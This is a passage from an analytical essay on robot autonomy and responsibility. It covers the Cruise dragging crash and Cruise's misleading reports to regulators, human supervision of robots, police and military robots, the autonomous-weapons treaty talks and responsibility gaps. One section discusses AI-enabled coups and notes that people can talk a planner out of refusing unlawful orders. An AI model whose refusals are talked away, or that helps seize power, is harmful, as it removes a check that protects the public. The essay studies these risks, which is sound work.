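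The first impact is more debatable. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided it. Koopman says that the car had tracked the woman for more than 30 seconds, then effectively lost track of her after the Nissan hit her. By Exponent's calculations, the car could have avoided her if it had started braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

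Koopman also argues that the car should have needed at least a remote assistant's approval before it moved again. It waited only a twentieth of a second, while Exponent cites research in which drivers took 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. The assistants, contractors in Arizona, received a three-second video of the collision, but the car did not wait for them to use it. One reported seeing her on the bonnet and hearing bumps, and another said the car was "already pulling over to the side".

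### What Cruise left out

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise director told colleagues in an online channel that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise met officials later that day. The company still told reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her, and showed them a video that left out the dragging.

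Cruise staff planned to play the full 45-second video in the meetings with regulators and answer questions. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, saying that it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

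Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. That finding looks weaker because Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

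Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). The Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, and the radio station KSFO reported a further $1.5 million fine from NHTSA. All three fines were for what Cruise told officials, not for the car's decision to pull over. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

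### Attention, automation bias and the number of robots

Requiring human approval would have given Cruise's assistants a chance to intervene, but people are often poor supervisors of machines that usually work. The operator of the Uber car in Tempe wasn't watching the road. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like display for rare signals, and they started missing more of them within half an hour.

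Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than one's own evidence. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flying task an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid were more likely to miss events that it failed to flag. Some also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. A care assistant whose screen shows "take her arm" at the top of a list of suggested answers may make the same mistake, especially after dozens of similar questions. Showing the assistant the resident's words and a live picture before any suggested answer would probably help.

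Humans can also make mistakes that have nothing to do with automation bias. In the Austin school-bus incident, Waymo's software sent the right question to a human remote assistant, who answered it incorrectly and made the decision worse.

The number of robots matters too. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who study human-robot interaction, proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can manage, which they call fan-out:

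fan-out = (time a robot can work unattended ÷ time a human spends helping it) + 1

If a care robot works for 10 minutes between calls and each call takes 2 minutes, one person can in theory supervise six robots. But that person would have no spare time, and if two robots called at once, one would have to wait. Even with three robots, there is about a 31% chance (1 − (10/12)²) that the person is already helping another robot when one calls. A robot holding someone's arm should therefore let go before it waits for help.

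Cruise told CNBC in November 2023 that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. At those rates, the formula gives a ceiling of 25 to 50 cars per assistant, so Cruise's staffing was within it. But the formula counts only the time spent on help that robots receive, so it leaves out cases where a robot misjudged a person and should have asked for help but didn't.

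### Meaningful human control

If a person at a screen can fail to control a robot, control must require more than that person's presence. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but also applied the idea to driverless cars.

- Tracking: the system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
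- Tracing: at least one human involved in designing or operating the system has to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a human to approve each movement. A robot that reliably let go whenever a resident objected could meet the tracking condition with nobody watching. A supervisor who approved every grip without time to look at the resident would add very little control.

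The Cruise car failed the tracking condition. Its designers presumably wanted the pull-over to protect people, but the manoeuvre responded to the supposed edge of the lane and not to the woman underneath. Whether it met the tracing condition is harder to judge. Engineers understood the manoeuvre, and remote assistants had evidence of what had happened, but apparently nobody had both kinds of knowledge in time to intervene. (Whether it is fair to blame a supervisor in that position is a separate question.)

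The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons count. If a care home's priority is serving lunch on time, a robot that pulls residents out of their chairs may be responding well to the home's reasons. The condition protects a resident only if her reasons for refusing count too. The theory also doesn't give engineers a numerical test, so someone still has to decide which reasons a robot must respond to and how reliably.

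### Who was controlling the robot in Macau?

When software and a human share control of a robot, it can be difficult to establish who chose a movement. Lusa's *Macau* (2026) reports the police account of one incident. At about 9 p.m. on 5 March 2026, a woman in her seventies was using her phone on a street in Macau when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her. The robot didn't touch her, but she felt ill and went to hospital, which later discharged her. The robot belonged to a tutoring centre, and the employee operating it said he was conducting a test.

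A representative of the centre gave a slightly different account. He told Audacy that the robot, a Unitree G1, had stopped behind the woman when she stopped to check her phone, and was waiting for her to move. The robot was using both programmed actions and remote human supervision.

The police account suggests that the employee was in control, while the centre's account suggests that the robot may have stopped by itself. Both could be true if he was supervising its route but not each movement. Neither account shows who chose to leave it standing so close behind her. Waiting there was the safe choice for avoiding a collision, but it frightened her.

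The woman shouted at the robot, and it raised its arms. Many viewers of the video interpreted this as surrender, but Zee News' *World's first 'robot arrest'* (2026) cites unnamed experts who called it a programmed response to obstacles. The operator could also have triggered it. Neither the viewers nor the woman could tell the cause from the gesture, and she had no way of knowing whether anyone was listening to her.

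Police led the robot away and, the South China Morning Post reports, returned it to its operator nearby, reminding him to be careful and aware of his surroundings. That is reasonable advice for someone steering a robot, but it is less useful if the software chose where to stop and he noticed the woman only when she noticed the robot.

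## What police, security and military robots may do to people

The woman in Macau could turn to the police about a tutoring centre's robot, but police forces, security firms and armies have robots too, and the people these robots act on usually can't send them away. A care home can hardly ever use force to override a resident's refusal, but police officers sometimes lawfully can, and soldiers may lawfully kill. The main test is therefore whether the law on the use of force allows the robot's action, rather than whether the person consents. That law is based on the assumption that a human is making the judgment.

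### Watching, flagging, warning and blocking

News stories about "robot police" often confuse what a machine does with what it decides. The table sorts some real cases by the most serious thing the machine does to a person.

| Action | Case | Who or what chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Observing and flagging | Dubai's DPR2 patrol vehicle | Software picks whom to report; officers choose the response |
| Observing and flagging | Robot police station in Bantian, Shenzhen | Apparently the same |
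| Warning | Traffic humanoids in Wuhu and Hangzhou | Apparently software, following traffic rules |
| Blocking | K5 security robot, San Francisco, 2017 | The charity that hired it |
| Using force | Bomb-disposal robot, Dallas, 2016 | Police officers |
| Using force | Police robot, Lubbock, Texas, 2024 | Police officers |
| Using force | NORINCO's Fuxi humanoid, on trial in 2026 | A remote operator, on present evidence |
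| Using force | Landmine | The mine's trigger; the soldiers who laid it did not choose the victim |

In the police and security cases, software chooses only the milder actions, and a human decides when to use force. The landmine, the simplest machine in the table, is the exception because it explodes without a human decision.

Dubai Police showed its upgraded DPR2, a driverless four-wheeled vehicle, at the World Police Summit in November 2026. According to Gulf News, it uses face recognition to look for wanted people, reads number plates, and uses "predictive behavioural analysis" to identify threats. If it detects a suspected theft, street fight or other crime, it alerts the operations room and officers take over. Predicting what someone will do with a blade is much harder than detecting it in their hand, and Gulf News gives no error rate for either task.

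Even a flag can affect how officers treat someone. Officers who receive an alert about a man with a knife will arrive expecting a knife, and may be quicker to draw their guns even if he is holding a folded umbrella. Because most alerts about rare threats are false, this could happen often.

The claims about Bantian are harder to check. NDTV Profit reported in September 2026 that the area had opened a police station with humanoids, wheeled robots, robot dogs, drones and patrol vehicles. The claim that they "detect suspicious behavior" and respond to emergencies comes from a social media post, with no explanation of what a robot does when it responds. The authorities say the robots assist officers rather than replace them. In Wuhu and Hangzhou, humanoids on traffic duty direct vehicles with gestures, identify some violations and give spoken warnings. A mistaken warning does little harm if nobody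 records it as an offence.

A robot can also block people without detecting anything about them. In 2017 the San Francisco SPCA, an animal charity, hired a wheeled K5 robot to patrol the pavements around its building. The charity said it wanted to reduce crime, but critics said the robot was there to keep homeless people from camping. The robot could do this just by driving past repeatedly. The charity withdrew the robot after people complained and the city warned that it needed a permit.

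### Robots that have used force

In July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and took cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, officers attached about half a kilogram of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the charge, killing him. This was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. The police chief approved the plan and officers carried it out by remote control, so the robot made no decisions.

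San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 on 29 November 2022 to let the city's police use robots in a similar way. The policy required an imminent risk to life, and only a few senior officers could give permission. A week later, after protests, the board reversed its decision, barred lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. The police robots were remote-controlled, so an officer, not software, would have chosen whom to kill.

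The Texas case involved less force. During a standoff at a motel in Lubbock in September 2024, officers drove a remote-controlled robot onto an armed man and pinned him to the ground until they could arrest him. This was almost certainly safer for him than a gunfight, but a heavy machine on someone's chest can stop their breathing. A remote operator has to notice on camera that a suspect has gone limp, which an officer kneeling on him could feel. The 2014 safety standard for personal care robots excludes police machines, so it would not have set a limit here.

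Fuxi, a humanoid from the Chinese state arms company NORINCO, appeared with a shield and baton at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. Finance.ua, relaying the Japanese agency Kyodo, reports that the robot can detect suspicious people, reproduce baton movements and push people back with the shield. Its developers used data from armed police officers to train these movements. An operator can also control Fuxi remotely, and the robot then copies the operator's movements in real time. The project is still in testing, and the public demonstrations do not show that Fuxi decides by itself to use force.

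They do show most of the parts that such a robot would need. If a developer connected the detector for suspicious people to the trained shield push, the software would change but the robot would look the same.

### Necessity and proportionality in policing

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises the human-rights rules for policing in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). (The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty.) Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary, as a last resort, in proportion to the threat and with precautions. Necessity means that nothing less harmful would work at that moment. Proportionality compares the harm the force does, including injuries to the suspect, with the harm it prevents. The United Nations' 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms allow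 officers to kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

American constitutional law is looser. Since the Supreme Court decided *Graham v. Connor* in 1989, courts have asked whether the force was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene. A robot complicates that question because there may be no officer on the scene. In Dallas, the police chief said other options would have put his officers in grave danger. But sending in a robot instead of an officer removes much of that danger, and the police can often wait. The remaining argument for killing the gunman is that he threatened other people. That argument is serious because he had just killed five officers and claimed to have planted bombs, but it would be weak if the police were facing a man alone in a room with a knife.

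Robots could make police more patient or make force easier to use, depending largely on the rules for using them. If a police department treats a robot's safety as equal to an officer's, the robot will not make its officers more patient. In *Humanoids in uniform*, Singh, an American police lieutenant, favours humanoids but recommends them only for low-risk work such as taking reports, translating and directing traffic. He notes that courts have yet to clarify whether a humanoid can lawfully take part in enforcement.

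### Distinction, proportionality and precaution in war

The law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, starts from a different position. Soldiers may generally attack enemy combatants without first trying something gentler. The main limits are:

- Distinction. Attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and so are combatants who are wounded, sick or surrendering.
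- Proportionality. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Unlike in policing, harm to the enemy fighter does not count.
- Precaution. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and cancel an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

A sensor and a fixed rule can apply parts of each test, in policing and in war:

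| Test | What a sensor and a rule can check | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity (police) | Distance, a visible weapon, whether a warning has played | Whether talking or waiting would work |
| Proportionality (police) | A ceiling on the type of force | How serious the threat is |
| Distinction | The sonar signature of a type of submarine | Whether a person is fighting, fleeing or surrendering |
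| Proportionality (war) | Blast radius, people detected nearby | What the advantage is worth, and how much harm is excessive |
| Precaution | Limits on time and area, cancelling if someone approaches | Whether another weapon, time or target would be better |

The middle column contains many reasons to hold fire but very few that are sufficient to justify firing. If a rule cancels a strike whenever a person-shaped object comes within 50 m, its false alarms make the army miss some targets. False alarms are much worse under a rule that orders a strike whenever a person-shaped object is carrying a rifle-shaped one, because they kill people such as farmers carrying hoes. Sensors and rules are therefore much better suited to vetoing force than to authorising it. Arkin's ethical governor had a veto of this kind.

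### What makes a weapon autonomous

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention after someone activates it. Selecting means choosing the particular person or object, and engaging means applying force to it. The weapon selects a target by comparing sensor readings with a target profile, a general description such as the shape, heat or speed of a type of military vehicle.

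Suppose a soldier sends a drone over a valley for two hours to look for tanks. If the drone finds one and strikes without waiting for approval, it is autonomous. The soldier knows what kind of thing it will hit, but not which one, or exactly where and when. The drone isn't autonomous in this sense if it sends back a picture and waits for approval, or if the soldier picks the tank and the drone only follows it, however well it flies by itself.

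The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so it includes landmines. It also covers some guns that shoot down incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area before attacking. This breadth explains why sources seem to disagree about whether such weapons exist yet. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* relays a report that experts have no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, while the ICRC says autonomous weapons are already used in armed conflict. The experts presumably mean machines that hunt people, but the ICRC also counts machines that shoot at missiles. It says armies typically use modern autonomous weapons against objects, mostly away from civilians, with an operator who can step in.

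Governments have argued for years over how to define autonomous weapons because the definition determines which weapons any new rules would cover. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a dispute in September 2025 over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage". The word appears in that December's draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), drawn up by the treaty members' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Each extra verb could narrow the definition. A state might argue that a mine doesn't identify anybody, or that a weapon falls outside the rules because a human did the identifying an hour earlier. The draft closes one such gap by stating that a weapon still counts if a human set the parameters of its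 targets.

### The case for banning weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would restrict the rest, mainly to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

Its main argument for the ban on targeting people is that a person's legal status can change after the weapon is activated. Since nobody reviews each strike, the commander has to judge at activation whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. A commander can do this for a warship, because it will still be a warship two hours later. But a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by collapsing or surrendering, and there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it only as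 a request to talk. A soldier lowering his rifle to raise his hands may also produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it.

Civilians are just as hard to classify, because their legal protection can depend on intentions that no camera can detect. In an ICRC example, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he plans to sell them for his own profit, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing them for the enemy.

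Using autonomous weapons in large numbers makes the problem worse. If each strike had a 2% chance of hitting someone who had just surrendered, 50 strikes would have about a 64% chance of hitting at least one such person (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The law does not require perfection, and a commander who took every feasible precaution may be innocent of a particular mistake. However, the ICRC argues that using large swarms of weapons that cannot recognise surrender could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

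The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, where the stricter rule of last resort applies, and to armed groups and criminals. Its proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the idea behind the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. This wording protects someone on foot but not the crew of a tank, even though a weapon whose profile described the tank would kill them too. The ICRC makes this distinction mainly for reasons of reliable identification, so the ban would not satisfy people who think it wrong for any machine to kill.

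### The case against a treaty

The United States argues that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, according to *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The other main arguments in the American paper are that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the states that ratified it, and that weapons with autonomous functions can endanger civilians less than weapons without them.

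Russia takes a similar view. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. India did not rule out further rules but asked for more time and warned against stigmatising the technology.

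The point about civilian safety is the most important. If a weapon that selects its own targets hit fewer civilians than a frightened 19-year-old soldier, banning it would lead to more deaths. But the armies' experience is poor evidence about weapons that select people, because it comes mostly from shooting at missiles and other military objects. The ICRC's proposal would still allow such attacks. It would also allow a munition that cancels its own strike when a civilian appears, provided that it attacked a suitable object.

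Non-binding rules are easier to revise than a treaty, but they may not be quicker to write, since the American plan allowed five years for it. The objection that a treaty binds only its members is stronger. The ICRC cites the mine ban as a model, but the United States and Russia never joined it, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. A ban can change how armies behave for decades, but some countries may still leave it when they feel threatened.

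### Geneva, November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report includes agreed elements on what the weapons are, the need for human judgment and control, and accountability. Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few states had made last-minute changes. The ICRC had already objected in August that the draft did not ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

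The treaty's review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on the opening day that both countries looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. Many countries supported such rules. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 in favour. The group's own *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a figure of 98 halfway through the conference, probably because it counts only states that declared their support there. But the convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block a decision. IBTimes UK reports that on the first day Russia alone held up the agenda over when observers could speak.

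The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gave the expert group another two years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the final text uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The instrument's legal nature remains open. The group will recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews.

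The group now has to produce something rather than just keep talking. However, the states that rejected a binding treaty in 2026 can reject it again in 2028. Supporters could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority and where 163 states backed a call for negotiations in October. They would probably get a treaty sooner that way, but without some of the countries most likely to build the weapons. Until one of these routes succeeds, existing law is the only binding limit on autonomous weapons that target people.

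### When nobody can refuse the order

Existing law depends partly on the people who carry out orders. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a police officer told to beat a peaceful protester can decline. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials. If obedient machines could do those people's work, a head of state or a small group could seize power without their consent.

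In August 1991, for example, when hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Robots that obeyed every order would have stormed the building. No army could attempt such an assault with the humanoid robots of 2026, so the argument is about machines that may exist later. It matters now because armies write their requirements years before the machines arrive.

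Engineers could build robots to refuse unlawful orders, and Davidson and colleagues recommend building AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with coups. A good refusal rule would have advantages over human conscience, because the threat of execution need not influence a robot and testers could try unlawful orders on it in advance.

A rule that robots must refuse unlawful orders faces two serious difficulties. First, the robot has to recognise that an order is unlawful, which raises all the problems of distinction again. A commander could also tell it that the protesters are armed, and it might have no way to check. Second, whoever controls the software can remove the rule, and the people most likely to give an unlawful order may also control the updates. Even people without that access can sometimes talk a planner out of refusing, as Lin and colleagues showed. The rule would therefore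 protect the public only if no commander, minister or company could change it alone, for example because changes also needed approval from a court or parliament. Armies may resist this, since a robot that refuses wrongly in battle could get soldiers killed.

The other reply is that people can't be relied on to refuse. In Józefów in Poland in July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion told his men that they could opt out of shooting the town's Jews. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen of some 500 men opted out at once. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and other soldiers fired on the crowds.

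These cases show that refusal often fails to protect the victims. But the possibility of refusal can still deter someone from giving the order, because he can't know in advance who will refuse. If a plot needs 20 commanders and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.9²⁰). In reality their choices are not independent, since fear spreads and people follow each other's example. And one refusal may not stop the plot, but the plotter still has to worry about it. If he uses 20 robot units running the same software instead, he can test one beforehand and know how all of them will respond.

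Human refusal is therefore a weak protection, but it would be hard to replace. The safest course is probably to build robots that refuse clearly unlawful orders and to keep enough humans involved that force still requires their cooperation. Remote control preserves some of the need for cooperation. In Dallas, the police chief still needed officers willing to attach the explosive and drive the robot.

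## Who is morally responsible for the robot's decision

Police officers controlled the robot that killed the gunman in Dallas, so it is fairly clear who was responsible for his death. Responsibility is harder to assign when software chooses the action. Suppose the care-home robot keeps its grip on the resident's forearm after she says no, and the struggle leaves a bruise. Nobody told the robot to hold on, and some philosophers think there may be no human she can fairly blame.

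### Two arguments for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is responsible if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
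3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules of behaviour. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict or prevent a particular action.
5. It is unfair to blame either of them for that action, and nobody else had more control.

In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. Matthias didn't think society could do without learning machines, so he wanted morality and law to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

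The third step may not fit a care robot whose model finished its training before delivery. But such a robot can invent a plan that nobody foresaw, so the fourth step could still be true. The move from the fourth step to the fifth is weaker. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge, such as the share of lifts that work almost perfectly, because it guarantees nothing about a particular case. Yet people often blame each other on the basis of such knowledge. A driver who speeds past a school can't predict which child will run out, but he is still to blame if he hits one.

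Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asks who has committed the war crime:

1. A war is just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it. Sparrow considers this the least respect that anyone owes an enemy.
2. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. The more it chooses for itself, the less they can control it, and blaming them becomes like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
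3. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as with artillery shells that may land off target. But if it really chooses its own targets, punishing the commander means punishing him for a decision he didn't control.
4. Holding the aircraft responsible would require a way to punish it, so it would have to be able to suffer. No machine in the foreseeable future can.
5. Nobody is left, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

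Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were still like artillery, so his conclusion is about more autonomous ones. He compares these with child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Although he doesn't say so, the comparison suggests that people can be responsible for deploying such a weapon without controlling everything it does. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them in combat, and it didn't need to find that he controlled everything they did there.

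### The choice to deploy

The same reasoning can apply to robots. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians, and so can the head of a car company who puts an unpredictable car on the road. Porter's doctoral thesis on unforeseen harms similarly traces responsibility to the humans who decided to delegate the task. On this view, a care home that knew its robot sometimes failed to notice when residents refused can't excuse itself by saying it didn't foresee a particular bruise.

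The reply is weaker when deploying the robot was reasonable. Suppose the home staged 3,000 refusals before buying the robot, and the robot let go every time. Its true failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If 20 residents each go to three meals a day and refuse one time in five, the robot handles 12 refusals a day, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean a failure about every 12 weeks. The home could have foreseen that somebody might eventually get hurt. But if its human carers bruised residents more often, buying the robot may have been the right decision, and it is hard to see what the home did wrong.

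Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept gaps of this kind. Society tolerates the occasional bridge collapse when everyone took reasonable care, and Simpson and Müller would tolerate similar failures in robots, provided that the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this could leave engineers to decide how much risk is acceptable. Care home residents should have some say in that decision because they would suffer the injuries.

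*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because a machine can spare people from choices in which every option wrongs someone. That might apply to a rescue robot that can reach only one of two people, but it doesn't apply to a robot getting a resident to lunch.

### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

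Sparrow looks for one person to take all the blame. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that a military chain of command already divides responsibility between people at different levels, and can do the same for autonomous weapons. A care home has a simpler chain, from the director who bought the robot to the manager who wrote the rota and the assistant who gave the order. But if responsibility is divided between ten people who each made a small and excusable mistake, a resident who was harmed may find that none of them did anything serious enough to deserve blame. Political theorists call this "the problem of many hands", and it existed in large organisations long before robots.

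*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person accept responsibility in advance. She would take a prestigious office and agree to answer for whatever the machine does, even if only this agreement connects her to its actions. A care home could appoint a manager on these terms, and residents would then know who answers for the robot. However, agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty. The home could also use the manager as a well-paid scapegoat to protect the people who actually made the decisions.

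### Whether anything is missing

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the gap exists. As *Tragic Choices* summarises his argument, there is no gap if responsibility traces back to some human. If it doesn't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Tigard also considers moral responsibility flexible enough to cover new technology, and suggests that it may be appropriate to attribute some kinds of responsibility to some machines.

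*Find the Gap* agrees that a lack of full knowledge or control can't be enough to create a gap, because people routinely act without them and others still hold them responsible. But it finds that Tigard gives no clear account of what justifies holding people responsible in this way. His dilemma also deals only with blame. Even if nobody deserves blame, the resident can still reasonably ask why the robot held on to her and whether it will do so again.

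Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's main contribution is to separate these questions. They distinguish four gaps, which could each arise in the resident's case:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the action to others | The care assistant doesn't know why the robot held on |
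| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its conduct to citizens | The council pays for the robots, but their supplier won't disclose how they work |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can act on it | Engineers treat the grip as a purely technical problem |

The distinction is useful because closing one gap may leave the others open. For example, compensation could pay for the resident's treatment without giving her an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing both machines and organisations for meaningful human control. One condition of such control, called tracing, is that somebody understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Designing for this control could prevent future gaps, but it doesn't settle whom to blame when a home has already bought a robot without it.

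### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, who may have had little control over the system, takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator for a crucial water level, so the operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error. But managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began and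 had kept the reactor running, and other people had designed the control room.

Elish also discusses the Uber crash in Tempe. The operator, who had been watching a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, which had programmed the braking delay. A person in a moral crumple zone may therefore deserve some blame but receive far too much.

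The care assistant on duty could easily end up in this position. The robot's log would record that she gave the order at half past twelve, but not that she had eleven other residents to feed. Elish's concept gives a reason to be suspicious of that log, but how much blame the assistant deserves depends on how much control she had compared with everyone else involved.

### Whom people blame in experiments

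People also blame robots. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end, Robovie scored the student's scavenger hunt wrongly and refused to award a $20 prize. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), 65% of the students said Robovie was at least partly to blame, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

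That is 26 people who had lost $20, so their reactions are weak evidence of how people would react to an injury. Time also points out that human operators in another room were controlling Robovie, so the students were blaming a machine for something humans had made it do.

Later experiments compared robots with different amounts of autonomy. In 2021 the psychologists Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan asked people to read about accidents and other failures at work involving a human and a robot, then divide the blame between the human, the robot and the circumstances. A robot operated by a human received almost as little blame as the circumstances, while an autonomous robot received almost as much as the human.

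People can blame a robot more without blaming humans less. In more recent experiments, people blamed a machine that had injured someone more when it was described as an autonomous robot, apparently because they saw it as having more humanlike agency. They blamed the humans in charge of safety about the same amount either way. This is mildly reassuring given the fear, expressed in Time, that if robots are to blame then nobody is.

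In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues described to people crashes in which a human and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes. People blamed the human more than the car, which supports Elish's argument.

All these later studies used written stories, and people's reactions don't establish who deserves blame. But they do suggest that wording affects whom people blame, so a company that calls its product "autonomous" may lead the public to direct some of their anger at the machine, as Bryson feared.

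### Who should answer for the bruise

We can compare the candidates by asking what each could foresee, what each could change, and whether each can answer to the resident. *Exploring stakeholder perspectives on autonomous systems answerability* (Hatherall, 2023) counts justifications, apologies, restitution and reform as forms of answering, along with explanations.

| Candidate | Could foresee | Could change | Can answer to her |
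|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That the model sometimes misses refusals | Training, warnings, whom it sells to | Only about the model in general |
| Robot maker | That the hand would grip frail arms | The grip, the force limit, automatic release | Partly, if it has the robot's records |
| Care home | Which residents bruise easily or often refuse | The robot's tasks, staffing, whether to use it at all | Yes, though it may need the maker's help to explain |
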